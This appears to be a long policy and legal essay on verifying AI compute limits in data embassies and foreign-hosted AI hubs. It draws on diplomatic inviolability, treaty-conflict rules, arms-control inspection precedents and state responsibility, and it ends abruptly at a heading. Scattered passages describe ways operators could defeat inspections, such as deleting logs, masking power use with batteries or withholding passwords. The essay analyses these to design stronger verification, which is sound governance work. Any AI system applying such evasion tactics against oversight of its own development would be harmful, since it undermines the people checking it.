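The surest way to check a list of chips is to enter the data hall and compare serial numbers. But the host may have promised the guest inviolability, which legally bars the host's authorities from entry, search or seizure without the guest's consent. This seems to be the strongest reason to think that inspectors could never verify what is in an enclave.

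### What inviolability covers

Inviolability is distinct from immunity, confidentiality and a choice of foreign law. Immunity concerns courts. Immunity from jurisdiction lets a state refuse to be a defendant, and immunity from execution prevents creditors from seizing property. Confidentiality concerns information, but police with a warrant may still search a building where a company keeps trade secrets. A choice of foreign law determines which rules apply inside a place, but not who may enter it.

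An enclave can have one of these protections without the others. In Bahrain, customer content can be under Swiss jurisdiction while the processors have no exemption from Bahraini law. The premises of Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg are inviolable, but no article in the text before Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés makes Estonian law apply inside them. Under Article 8, the agreement itself is governed by international and EU law, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg law.

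Inspectors need to enter the data embassy even if they only want to count chips, though they don't need a court judgment or a copy of the guest's data for that.

### Why a data centre is not automatically an embassy

Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects the "premises of the mission", which Article 1 defines as buildings, or parts of buildings, used for the purposes of the mission. Article 3 lists a mission's main functions, such as representing the state, protecting its nationals and negotiating with the host. Storing a population register fits that list poorly, and training a commercial AI model doesn't fit it at all. Under Article 12, a state also needs the host's express consent to open mission offices outside the town where its embassy is.

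Article 22 does protect servers inside a real embassy, because it covers property on the premises as well as the premises themselves. A state could probably run a rack of AI chips in its embassy's basement with full protection. One rack of 72 chips would count as a cluster under MIRI's drafts, so this is a loophole, but no ordinary embassy could power a hub of 100,000 chips.

In its memorandum to the Chambre des Députés, Luxembourg's government wrote that Estonia's data centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to the agreement. It used almost the same wording for Monaco's data centre in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022). The immunities exist because the governments wrote them into treaties. Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, sees this use of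 treaties as a strength. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), she argues that states can exercise digital sovereignty abroad by tailoring international law to the purpose.

A data embassy's server racks have whatever inviolability the bilateral treaty grants, which can be more or less than a physical embassy has. Industry descriptions are often less precise. In ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*, the Gartner analyst Daniel Nieto says that a true data embassy's server racks have the same inviolability as a physical embassy. Agnes Kasper, who heads the law branch of NATO's cyber defence centre, says in the same article that there is consensus that existing international rules apply.

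If a treaty copies the embassy rules, misuse of the site will not entitle the host to enter. Article 41 forbids a state to use its embassy in ways incompatible with the mission's functions, but a breach doesn't end the protection in Article 22. In April 1984, someone inside the Libyan embassy in London fired at a crowd of protesters and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. The police surrounded the building but stayed out. They searched it 13 days after the shooting, once Britain had broken off diplomatic relations and the Libyans had left. In that time, the hypothetical hub could complete about 44 training runs, each at the limit in MIRI's drafts.

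The International Court of Justice explained the principle in 1980, when it ruled against Iran over the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. Diplomatic law allows a host that suspects abuse to expel the diplomats or break off relations, but not to enter the embassy.

The inviolability of a data embassy may be slightly weaker than that of a real embassy. A state injured by another state's breach may normally suspend some of its own obligations to that state in response. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility exclude the inviolability of diplomatic premises from such countermeasures, but that exception may not cover a data centre that isn't diplomatic premises.

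### The agreements with Estonia and Monaco

Luxembourg's two agreements are similar but differ on who may enter.

| Subject | Estonia (signed 2017) | Monaco (signed 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected premises | A dedicated space in a data centre | A dedicated space in a data centre |
| Entry | Luxembourg's officials need the approval of Estonia's authorised representative | Only Monaco's officials, authorised agents and judicial authorities; other officials, from Luxembourg or abroad, need Monaco's prior consent |
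| Emergencies | Approval presumed for a fire, or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety | Consent presumed for a fire, or another emergency that requires access to protect the premises |
| Equipment | Immune from every form of legal process | Immune from execution |
| Data | Inviolable, as Estonian archives | Inviolable |
| Privileges for individuals | None | None |

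Estonia's protected premises in Luxembourg are only a space within a larger building. With Luxembourg's permission alone, inspectors could reach the outside wall of that space and perhaps see the building's transformers and cooling equipment. If a Saudi hub occupied a whole data centre, the bar on inspection might begin at the outer fence.

Article 3 of the Estonian agreement bars officials "of Luxembourg" from entering without approval. Read literally, it does not apply to an inspector from an international body. But Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the premises against any intrusion, and an inspector without Estonia's approval would be an intruder. In its memorandum, the government also interprets Article 3 as excluding anyone Estonia has not authorised. Monaco's agreement avoids this ambiguity because it covers foreign officials and requires Luxembourg to admit only people on Monaco's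 list.

The emergency clauses are unlikely to help inspectors. Luxembourg might argue that shutting down a dangerous AI system was an immediate protective measure, but counting chips is not one. Guest states also have reason to read such clauses narrowly. After a fire at the US embassy in Moscow in March 1991, American officials said KGB officers had entered with the firefighters and taken documents.

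Luxembourg would probably also breach the agreement if it cut the electricity to make Estonia admit inspectors, because Article 2 requires it to provide the premises "in full working condition". Saudi Arabia would similarly pledge to safeguard a private hub's connectivity and resources, according to O'Connell.

Luxembourg has more freedom to approach the staff. Neither agreement gives individuals any privileges, so Luxembourg could question an Estonian engineer outside the premises, although the engineer might claim the immunity that foreign officials generally have for official acts.

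Article 7 forbids Estonia to use the premises in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. If Estonia had joined a compute treaty, a training run there that violated the treaty would also breach this article. Luxembourg's remedy would be arbitration, which is slow. Each side has two months to appoint an arbitrator, and if the panel is still incomplete after three months, either side may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing members.

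Luxembourg could also end the agreement, but it would have to give 24 months' notice and then hand the equipment over to Estonia's representative, so inspectors might not see the machines until they were being removed.

### Immunities in the Saudi draft

The Saudi draft, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, would give private hubs "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". This is broader than Luxembourg's agreements because it includes staff. The "technology stack" would presumably include the processors. Each bilateral agreement would determine which immunities are "appropriate".

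The emergency exception may cover more than fires and national emergencies, because Middle East Briefing also lists floods and cybersecurity threats. If a model in the hub were attacking outside networks, Saudi officials would have a good argument for entering, but a training run that exceeded a treaty limit would not in itself be a cybersecurity threat. The exception would admit Saudi authorities, not international inspectors.

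The draft is less clear about the immunities of extended hubs, but Al Tamimi & Company report that the provisions for private hubs also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. If they are right, a bilateral agreement that didn't mention immunities could make a company's data hall as hard to enter as a government's. That would be strange for a commercial site, and the extended model targets major AI and cloud companies, according to CST's announcement. H, the host, and G, the guest, could avoid this result with one sentence in their agreement.

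The summaries mention no privileges for virtual hubs, so Saudi officials could enter one under Saudi law and take inspectors with them. The inspectors could count the machines, though they might need help from a customer's home state to read that customer's files. Even if the final statute added immunities, they would not excuse Saudi Arabia from a treaty duty to give access, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) a state can't use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

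### Who could let inspectors in

The argument that inviolability blocks verification has two premises: the host state has promised not to enter the hub, and inspectors can reach a site only with the host's permission. On this argument, nobody can let inspectors into the hub, because the host can't give permission to enter a place that it may not enter itself.

The host state has agreed not to enter the data embassy without the guest state's consent, which the guest state can give at any time. Assange's protection in the Ecuadorian embassy ended when Ecuador's ambassador invited the police in. The guest state could similarly admit two named inspectors for one afternoon and limit them to counting chips.

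The second premise is true but incomplete. Inspectors need H's permission to cross the border and reach the building, and G's permission to enter it. If both states consent, they can admit the inspectors, though in practice the operator must also cooperate. Inviolability therefore prevents inspection only if G refuses, and whether G may lawfully refuse depends mostly on which states have joined the treaty.

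| H in the treaty | G in the treaty | Access to the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | G should consent, and refusing would probably put it in breach |
| Yes | No | G may refuse, and H owes access that it cannot lawfully give |
| No | Yes | G can open the door, but H may refuse visas |
| No | No | Neither state owes access |

In the first case, G would probably have to consent, but MIRI's drafts don't expressly require it. They put the duty to admit a challenge inspection on the nation where the site is, which is H. G would still have to carry out the treaty in good faith, and blocking an inspection that it had agreed other parties could request would be hard to reconcile with that. A clause requiring each party to consent to inspections of its sites abroad would remove the doubt.

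### When the host has promised both access and abstention

Suppose H signs a hub agreement with G in 2027 and a compute treaty in 2030. The compute treaty obliges H to let inspectors into a data embassy that the hub agreement bars H from entering. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers conflicts between successive treaties. No court is known to have applied it to a data embassy, but the outcome would depend on whether G also joined the compute treaty.

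If G did join, the later treaty would prevail between H and G wherever the two conflicted, so G could no longer hold H to its 2027 promise. G could argue that Article 30 doesn't apply, because it covers only treaties "relating to the same subject-matter", and one agreement is about hosting data while the other is about limiting AI. G could also argue that a specific rule about one building should prevail over a general rule about inspections. A study group of the International Law Commission took a broader view in 2006 and asked whether carrying out one treaty affects the other. The two treaties overlap on that test, because both govern who may enter the same room.

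If H and G signed the hub agreement after joining the compute treaty, Article 41 would stop them from closing a data hall to the other parties' inspectors, even though the rule that the later treaty prevails would seem to favour inviolability. Under Article 41, two parties cannot change a multilateral treaty between themselves if the change affects the other parties' rights or defeats the treaty's purpose, and closing the hall would do both.

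If G never joined the compute treaty, Article 34 would protect it, because a treaty can't create obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Under Article 30, the hub agreement would govern H's relations with G, and the compute treaty would govern H's relations with the other parties to that treaty. Both agreements would remain in force, so H would have to break one of its promises and answer to whichever side it let down. It might well break the promise whose breach would harm it less.

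Article 103 of the UN Charter offers a narrow way out of this deadlock. A member's obligations under the Charter, including its duty to carry out binding Security Council decisions, prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. In 1992, Libya argued that a 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage entitled it to try the two Lockerbie bombing suspects itself. The Security Council had ordered Libya to hand them over, and the International Court of Justice refused Libya interim protection because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty.

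The UN Security Council's decisions can also affect embassy property. In 2016, the Council required states to stop North Korea from using its property abroad for anything but diplomatic or consular work. A Berlin court ruled in January 2020, based on those sanctions, that a hostel on the North Korean embassy's land had to close.

A compute treaty would not have this priority merely because many states had signed it. The Council would have to order access to the hub, and any of its five permanent members could veto the order. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI companies.

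Treaty drafters can also settle the conflict in advance, as the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court does in favour of the older promise. Under Article 98, the court may not request a surrender that would make a state violate certain immunities or agreements with another state, unless the other state cooperates. The United States, which is not a party, used this article to sign agreements with about a hundred governments to protect its nationals from surrender. If a compute treaty had a similar clause, G could stay outside the treaty and keep inspectors out of its hubs through separate agreements with each host.

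The North Atlantic Treaty has the opposite rule. In Article 8, each member declares that none of its existing agreements conflicts with the treaty and promises not to sign any that would. A similar rule for compute would bar H from offering inviolability against inspectors in any new hub agreement. H would also have to renegotiate or end its older agreements. If the notice period were like Estonia's, a guest that refused to renegotiate could keep its hall closed to inspectors for two more years.

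### Consent in advance

An advance waiver is a clause in which G consents, before the hub opens, to inspections. It would suit the Saudi draft because bilateral agreements would already set the limits of a private hub's immunities. Estonia and Luxembourg could add one to their agreement by mutual written consent, and it would take effect 30 days after both confirmed they had met their constitutional requirements.

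A generally worded waiver of immunity might not be enough to permit inspection. In October 2012, Ghana detained the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, at the request of an investment fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds. The bonds contained a broad waiver of Argentina's immunity, and a Ghanaian judge held that it covered the ship. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered the ship's release that December but did not finally decide what the waiver covered.

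A hub's waiver should therefore name the compute treaty and explicitly allow the verification body's inspectors to enter. It should also cover the equipment and records they need, because wording like Estonia's protects these separately from the premises. G could keep its registers and other files outside the waiver. The waiver would need to last through any wind-down period, since Reed Smith reports that the Saudi privileges would outlast termination.

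H and G could still agree later to delete the waiver clause. If the compute treaty required the waiver, deleting it would breach the treaty, and the other parties would not have to rely on a bilateral agreement they never signed. None of this would bind G if it refused to sign. H would then have to choose between hosting the hub and keeping its treaty promises, but it could choose before any chips arrived.

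### What inspectors could measure from outside

Even without G's consent, inspectors could learn a good deal from electricity meters outside the protected premises. If a hub draws $P$ kilowatts and each chip needs $p$ kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the hub's capacity in H100-equivalents is at most about

$$N = \frac{P}{p} \times r$$

where $r$ is the number of H100s that one chip equals. For the hypothetical hub, 140 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per H100 gives 100,000. But suppose the hall contains Blackwell chips that need 2 kilowatts each and equal 2.5 H100s. The same reading would then mean 70,000 chips and 175,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who didn't know the model could be wrong by 75 per cent.

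The meter is much more useful for a small data embassy. On H100s at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes roughly 980 megawatt-hours. With a 50-kilowatt supply, an embassy would need more than two years to finish the run, or more than a year with the Blackwell chips. Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten both times, but a sealed meter and a low power limit could still rule out a quick forbidden run without anyone entering the premises.

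Cooling provides a check on the electricity meter, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. A hub that also used hidden generators would give off more heat than its metered supply could produce.

Deliveries would be hard to hide as well. The hypothetical hub would need 12,500 eight-chip servers, which at about 130 kilograms each would weigh more than 1,600 tonnes. Estonia may send official communications by diplomatic courier, but that right doesn't cover servers. H's customs officers could record the serial numbers at the border and again when old machines left. The verification body would then have most of the uranium accountants' equation. It could calculate from deliveries and removals how many chips should be inside, but it couldn't compare that figure with an actual count.

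Network traffic is a harder case. MIRI's drafts rely on measuring it, but Article 6 of the Estonian agreement forbids restrictions on the premises' communications and protects their confidentiality. Measuring the volume of traffic without reading it might comply with that article, though Estonia could reasonably object that the volume alone reveals information.

None of these measurements would identify who started a job or which model it produced. Swings in the hub's power use can suggest a training run, because thousands of chips training one model together tend to pause and restart in step. An operator could hide the swings with batteries or pointless calculations. Inspectors would need the operator's logs to distinguish a lawful run of $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP from a forbidden one of $1.1 \times 10^{24}$. Under wording like Estonia's, logs stored on the premises would be inviolable archives,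 so permission to enter the room would not by itself allow inspectors to read them.

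## Who can admit inspectors to a site on another state's territory

Inspectors need separate permissions to enter the country, enter the hub and see what is inside. H, the host state, grants entry to the country. G, the guest state, grants entry to a private hub, while the operator, and perhaps G too, grants entry to an extended one. Several parties may control access to what is inside. G may protect its own registers, the operator has the passwords to the job records, and a customer that encrypts its files may be the only one able to read them.

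Governments faced a similar problem in the late Cold War, when they had to arrange inspections of one state's weapons on another state's soil. Three treaties from 1987 to 1993 took much the same approach, giving the lead to the state that had the weapons and requiring the host to help.

### Soviet inspectors at American bases in Europe

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Only those two states were parties, but many of the missiles were in allied countries. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) lists 182 deployed American missiles in West Germany, 119 in Britain, 108 in Italy and 20 in Belgium as of 1 November 1987. The Netherlands had a base at Woensdrecht but no missiles yet. The Soviet Union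 had shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

The treaty let each side inspect the other's sites in these "basing countries", but two states cannot give each other access to a third state's territory. The United States therefore made a separate agreement with the five allied basing countries on 11 December 1987, three days after signing the treaty. The text is online as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1997; the year is a misprint). The agreement entered into force on 1 June 1988, the same day as the treaty. The Soviet Union made its own arrangements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

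The United States thus promised the Soviet Union access to the American bases and remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for them, while the allies promised the United States that they would help. If Belgian officials had kept a Soviet team waiting at Brussels airport, the Soviet Union could have held the United States responsible, and the United States would have had to take it up with Belgium.

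Most of the allies' deadlines were stricter than the American ones, which gave the United States time to pass on their answers.

| Step | American deadline towards the Soviet Union | Allies' deadline towards the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a list of proposed inspectors | 20 days | 15 days |
| Issue visas | 30 days | 25 days |
| Approve a flight plan | 3 hours before take-off, for a plan filed at least 6 hours before | 90 minutes after hearing of it |
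| Get the team to the site | 9 hours after the team names it | 9 hours after the team names it |
| Give notice of a new entry airport | 5 months | 6 months |

The allies gave inspectors permission to enter their countries long before any particular inspection. They could object to an inspector only because of a past criminal offence or expulsion. The visas lasted at least two years.

For a short-notice inspection, the Soviet Union had to give at least 16 hours' notice before its team landed. The notice listed the airport and the inspectors but not the base, and the United States had to pass it on to the ally immediately. The team named the base between 4 and 24 hours after landing. Within an hour, the United States had to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving the base. Up to ten inspectors could spend 24 hours at the base, or 32 if the escorts agreed.

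The United States chose the escorts, but the ally could nominate one or more of them, and base staff also joined. The escorts decided where the inspectors could travel. Before the team left the airport, the ally's officials could examine the team's equipment with the Americans and impound anything unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors could not use their own cameras. If they wanted a photograph, an escort took it with an instant camera that made two prints, one for each side.

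Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each first inspect nearly every site the other had declared, to check the initial figures. Each side could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or up to 185 over 13 years. No more than half of each year's inspections could be in any one basing country. Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019) records that the American and Soviet team leaders signed the report on the last of 654 SS-20 missiles together in May 1991.

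A private hub could use this arrangement with few changes, with G in place of the United States and H in place of Belgium. G would be responsible to the verification body for access, and H would have agreed in advance to provide visas, flight approvals and transport. An extended hub would need a third promise, from the operator to G, to admit inspectors. The US government could order a base commander to open a gate, but G may have no such authority over a company from O, the operator's home state, unless the hub agreement or G's law provides it.

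The INF treaty also left out a weapon that two states shared. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles with American warheads. The Soviet Union wanted to include the warheads, but the United States replied that the talks covered only American and Soviet missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the matter outside the treaty by announcing that West Germany would dismantle its missiles if the two powers destroyed theirs. A compute treaty between the United States and China could leave a similar gap if H owned the chips in a hub and an American company ran the jobs.

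### Stationed forces under the CFE treaty

The CFE treaty had a more direct solution because the host states were parties too. Under its *Protocol on Inspection* (Federation of American Scientists), the "inspected" state was normally the one whose territory the inspectors were on. But if a site contained only another state's weapons, that "stationing" state took over the inspected state's rights and duties inside the site. At a mixed site, each state had those rights and duties for its own weapons.

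Inspectors had to notify both states at the same time, at least 36 hours before landing. The host issued the visas, and the escort team normally included people from both states. At an American base in Germany, for example, Germany would admit the inspectors to the country and an American would lead the escorts inside the base.

The protocol also covered a building, or part of one, that another state used by agreement. Inspectors could enter only if that state had a representative on the escort team. This rule would suit a hub made up of a few fenced-off rows in H's data centre, but G could block the inspection by failing to send anyone. The protocol reduced that risk by requiring the state using the building to appoint a liaison officer who would be available at the point of entry.

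Each state had to accept a yearly quota of inspections, which in the treaty's final phase was 15 per cent of its declared units and storage sites. An inspection of a declared site counted against the quota of the state whose forces were there, even if the site was in another country. A challenge inspection, which could cover any area of up to 65 square kilometres, counted against the quota of the state whose territory was inspected.

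Suppose H has 80 data centres of its own and hosts 20 private hubs for G, which has no other sites. H would have to accept 12 inspections a year and G three. Inspectors could not spend all 15 on G's hubs, because a stationing state's share of the inspections could not exceed its share of the sites in the host country. They could also make up to three challenge inspections on H's territory. As under MIRI's drafts, these would count against H's quota even if the suspected chips were G's.

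This rule would not automatically cover an extended hub. It applied to equipment in service with a state's armed forces, whereas a company's chips are not in any state's service. Unless the treaty provided otherwise, H would be the inspected state and would have to give inspectors access to a hall it might have promised not to enter. A clause that treated G as the stationing state for every hub under G's law would solve this.

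Some of the CFE's rules on access would fail in a data centre. Escorts could keep inspectors out of any room whose only entrances were doors for people, up to two metres wide. A tank cannot fit through such a door, but a server rack can, since it is about 60 centimetres wide. The INF treaty would have a similar weakness, because it let inspectors look inside only buildings, vehicles and containers large enough to hold an item they were looking for.

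### The Host State in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention calls a country that has another party's facilities on its territory a "Host State". Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the other party has the rights and duties of the inspected state, and the host must "facilitate" the inspection and provide support. The convention's secretariat notifies both states at the same time. The inspection team must be able to enter the host country immediately and reach the site within 12 hours of landing.

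Each state can reject individual inspectors, but only before it receives notice of an inspection. A compute treaty with this rule would avoid the last-minute disputes over team members that MIRI's drafts allow.

The annex also covers sites that involve a state outside the convention. If only G had joined, it would have to take "all necessary measures" to get its hub inspected, including persuading H to accept the inspectors. If only H had joined, it would have the duties of both the host and the inspected state. In either case, a party that failed to get the inspectors in would have to show that it had done everything necessary.

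That is only a duty to try. H could write to G several times, be refused each time, and argue that it had complied, even though the inspectors still did not know how many chips were in the hall. If H signed the hub agreement after joining the treaty, the other parties could reply that the necessary measures included refusing to promise inviolability. That argument is much weaker if the hub agreement came first.

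The annex refers to facilities "of" a party, which fits a government's private hub better than a company's extended hub. It gives the operator's home state no separate role, so O would not have to admit anyone. But O could still slow an inspection. If O were the United States, the company's engineers might need an export licence before they could explain controlled chip technology to a foreign inspector.

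### From the request to the open door

The table shows how an inspection of the hypothetical extended hub might go under a treaty that H, G and O had all joined. The treaty would combine the shortest INF timings with the Host State rule and make G the inspected state.

| Hours after the request | What happens | Who must act | How the operator could cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | H and G accept the list of inspectors, and H issues visas | H and G | None |
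| 0 | The verification body announces a visit to H without naming the site | H and G acknowledge it | None, unless someone warns it |
| 16 | The team lands, and officials examine its equipment | H and G | Object to a device that connects to its servers |
| 20 | The team names the hub, and no chips may leave | G and the operator | Stop a job and delete its records |
| By 29 | The team reaches the gate | H | Require safety training or new passes |
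| By 30 | The briefing ends and the hall opens | G and the operator | Demand a court order |
| Afterwards | Inspectors count chips and read the logs | G and the operator | Withhold passwords or claim a fault |

In 30 hours the hub could complete four training runs at the limit in MIRI's drafts. The delay matters less for a cap on capacity, because nobody could secretly move 12,500 servers out of the building in ten hours. But the operator could remove a few in a van, so inspectors would need people at the exits. INF inspectors could also be stationed at exits, but they had to search only vehicles big enough to carry a missile or other treaty equipment, while inspectors at a hub would have to search every car.

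Deleting records is a more serious problem, because it takes seconds. The risk would be lower if the operator continuously sent a sealed copy of its logs to a second site, where the operator could not alter the copy. The seal would keep the contents secret until G and the inspectors agreed to open it. This would only help if the logs were accurate to begin with.

The operator's safest excuse for keeping inspectors out might be that the law requires a warrant. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it set the condition that the government must get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection on American territory if the site's owner refuses consent. If G had a similar rule for its hubs, the operator could refuse the team entry until a judge in G issued a warrant.

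Even a court order might not get inspectors into the site. G's judge could fine the company, but G's police cannot force entry in H unless H agrees, and H may have promised to keep its own police out. The hub agreement would therefore have to specify who could force entry. It could let H's police act at the request of G's representative, so neither state would need to station a police force at the hub.

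The inspection terms should also be in a separate agreement that stays in force if the hub agreement ends. If H cancelled the hub on national security grounds, G's law and G's duty to help inspectors might lapse while the chips were still in the hall. H would then become the inspected state. A similar change occurred when the Soviet Union broke up, leaving six successor states with sites that INF inspectors could visit. The United States had to negotiate new entry airports, communications links and cost-sharing arrangements to continue the inspections.

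### Managed access and the secrets in a data hall

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that faces a challenge inspection can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty through "managed access". It negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see, and can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to relevant chemicals. If it refuses full access to a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the room contains nothing forbidden. The CFE treaty had simpler rules. According to the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), the inspected state could cover sensitive objects, and inspectors needed permission to photograph sensitive points.

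These negotiations can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they land, and the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive. In those 120 hours, the hypothetical hub could complete 17 runs at the limit set in MIRI's drafts. Nobody knows how well the procedure would work in a real dispute, because no party is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997.

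A hub would contain several kinds of secrets, and their owners would want different things hidden.

| Secret | Whose it is | How to shield it | What inspectors would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population registers, tax files and encryption keys | G | Switch off screens and cover the storage racks | Proof that the covered racks contain no AI chips |
| Customers' names and how much computing each one buys | The operator and its customers | Replace names with code numbers | The size of each job, and a way to match one customer's jobs across hubs |
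| Training code and finished models | The operator or its customers | Let inspectors read selected parts on site but copy nothing | Enough detail to estimate the total FLOP |
| Network layout and cooling design | The operator | Let only escorts take photographs | The number and model of the chips |

Inspectors would not have to open every server to check the operator's list. The chemical convention allows "random selective access", in which inspectors choose a number of buildings, or parts of one, to look at. In a hub they could choose servers. If a share $f$ of the servers differ from the list, the chance that a random sample of $n$ servers includes at least one of them is about

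$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 5 per cent of the entries are false, a sample of 60 servers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. If only 1 per cent are false, inspectors need about 300 servers for the same chance. The operator would have to interrupt some customers' jobs to open the servers, but 300 servers is a small part of 12,500. The sample would not reveal chips in a room missing from the floor plan, so inspectors would also have to walk through the building.

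Managed access could therefore work quite well for a cap on capacity. A limit on training runs is much harder to check this way, because inspectors need information that an AI company would want to keep from its competitors, such as the logs showing how large its latest model is and how long it took to train. A chemical company, by contrast, can hide its recipe for a paint pigment without hiding anything about weapons.

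One option is a program that reads the logs inside the hub and reports only whether each job stayed under the limit. G, the operator and the verification body would all have to examine the program beforehand, and the inspectors would need a way to confirm that it was reading the real logs. They could compare its results with the hub's electricity use. A large gap would justify asking to see more, but G and the operator would still have to agree.

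## Which state answers for a breach

Suppose inspectors find in a hub's logs a training run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the limit in MIRI's drafts. G, the guest state, had declared every chip in the hub correctly. The declaration settles which state's total includes the chips, but not which state is responsible for the run. Similarly, Turkey accounts for the fuel at Akkuyu, but if a Russian engineer stole some of it, the theft would not be an act of the Turkish state.

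The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains the full text of the general rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission adopted in August 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct can be an omission, so a state may be responsible for failing to stop a company even if none of the company's acts count as the state's.

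A compute treaty could replace any of these rules, because more specific rules take precedence under Article 55. No court is known to have applied the general rules to a compute enclave.

### Officials in a private hub

Under Article 4, whatever a state's officials do in their official capacity is an act of that state. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) applies this rule to junior officials and to commercial conduct. If G's civil servants trained the forbidden model in a private hub, the run would be G's act even if G planned to sell the model. The Saudi draft is consistent with this, since Al Tamimi & Company (2025) report that guest countries would be fully responsible for managing a private hub's operations.

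G would still be responsible if its engineers had disobeyed orders, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority. An engineer who secretly sold computing time at night would be a harder case. The International Law Commission cites the *Caire* case, in which two Mexican officers shot a French national after failing to extort money from him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that came with it. An engineer who used an administrator password issued by G would arguably have done the same.

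G could not shift responsibility to H, the host state, just because G's officials worked there. Under Article 6, responsibility shifts only if G puts the officials at H's disposal, to work for H under H's exclusive direction. The commentary contrasts this with the case of Swiss officers who handled customs and immigration in Liechtenstein under a 1923 treaty. Liechtenstein had not yet joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so the officers' acts could not have breached it if they were Liechtenstein's alone. The European Commission of Human Rights treated the acts as Swiss because the officers answered only to Swiss law and exercised Swiss public authority. By the same reasoning, G could not escape a compute treaty by putting a private hub in a country that had not joined the treaty.

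### A company in an extended hub

A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to any state. Article 5 makes an exception for companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison. The exception covers only their use of that authority. If a railway company has police powers, its policing counts as the state's act but its ticket sales do not. The operator of an extended hub might act for G when issuing G's digital identity cards, but not when training a chatbot for its own subscribers.

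G's law would govern the hub, but Article 5 requires that law to specifically grant public power, not just permit a business.

Article 8 covers conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls. In 1986, the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government with heavy American subsidies and other support. The Court held that even general control over a dependent force did not make the United States responsible for all the force's acts. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

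The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court kept the stricter one in 2007. Under the stricter test, G would be responsible if one of its ministers told the company to start the run. A subsidy or an operating licence would not be enough, and American export conditions would not make the run an act of the United States. The test applies to each run separately, so a state could control a hub for the purpose of counting its chips without being responsible for every run on them.

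State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state either. The International Law Commission mentions a claim over property seized by a state-owned oil company, where the seizure was not attributable to the state because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct it. If Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain carried out a forbidden run, other states would need evidence that the Saudi government had used its ownership to bring it about.

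G could also become responsible after the fact. Under Article 11, a state that acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own is responsible for it. The International Court applied this idea to Iran in 1980, after Iran's leaders endorsed the militants' seizure of the American embassy and decided to prolong it. If G's government took over the forbidden model for its own ministries, knowing how the company had trained it, other states could argue that G had adopted the training run as its own.

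Without such evidence, a commercial run in an extended hub would not be an act of any state. According to the commentary, a specific undertaking or guarantee can change this. The guarantee Pinsent Masons describes would not be enough, because G would owe it only to H. A compute treaty would need a guarantee that G owed to all the parties.

### Helping another state to break the rules

H might be responsible for helping because it supplies the land and electricity. Article 16 applies when a state knowingly assists another's wrongful act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state did it. If G's officials carried out the run in a private hub, H would therefore be responsible only if it knew the circumstances and had itself joined the treaty. Moynihan (2016), in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, describes similar disputes over countries that opened their airspace or territory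 to the forces invading Iraq in 2003.

Article 16 covers help given to a state, not to a company. If O's company carried out the run in an extended hub on its own initiative, H could have known everything about it and still not be responsible under this article.

Several states can also be responsible for the same act, for instance if H and G ran a laboratory together. Article 47 allows other states to bring a claim against any of them, although an injured state can't recover more than it lost. In 1989, for example, Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining under the joint trusteeship of Australia, Britain and New Zealand. Australia objected that the other two weren't parties to the case, but the International Court let it continue.

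A single state might instead divide a run among several hosts. If G split the run equally among four private hubs in four countries, it would pass the limit during the second hub's share. Under Article 15, a breach made up of several acts dates back to the first of them, so G could not defend the first hub's work as a separate, lawful run. But each host would be responsible for assisting G only if that host knew about the work in the other hubs.

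### The Corfu Channel mines

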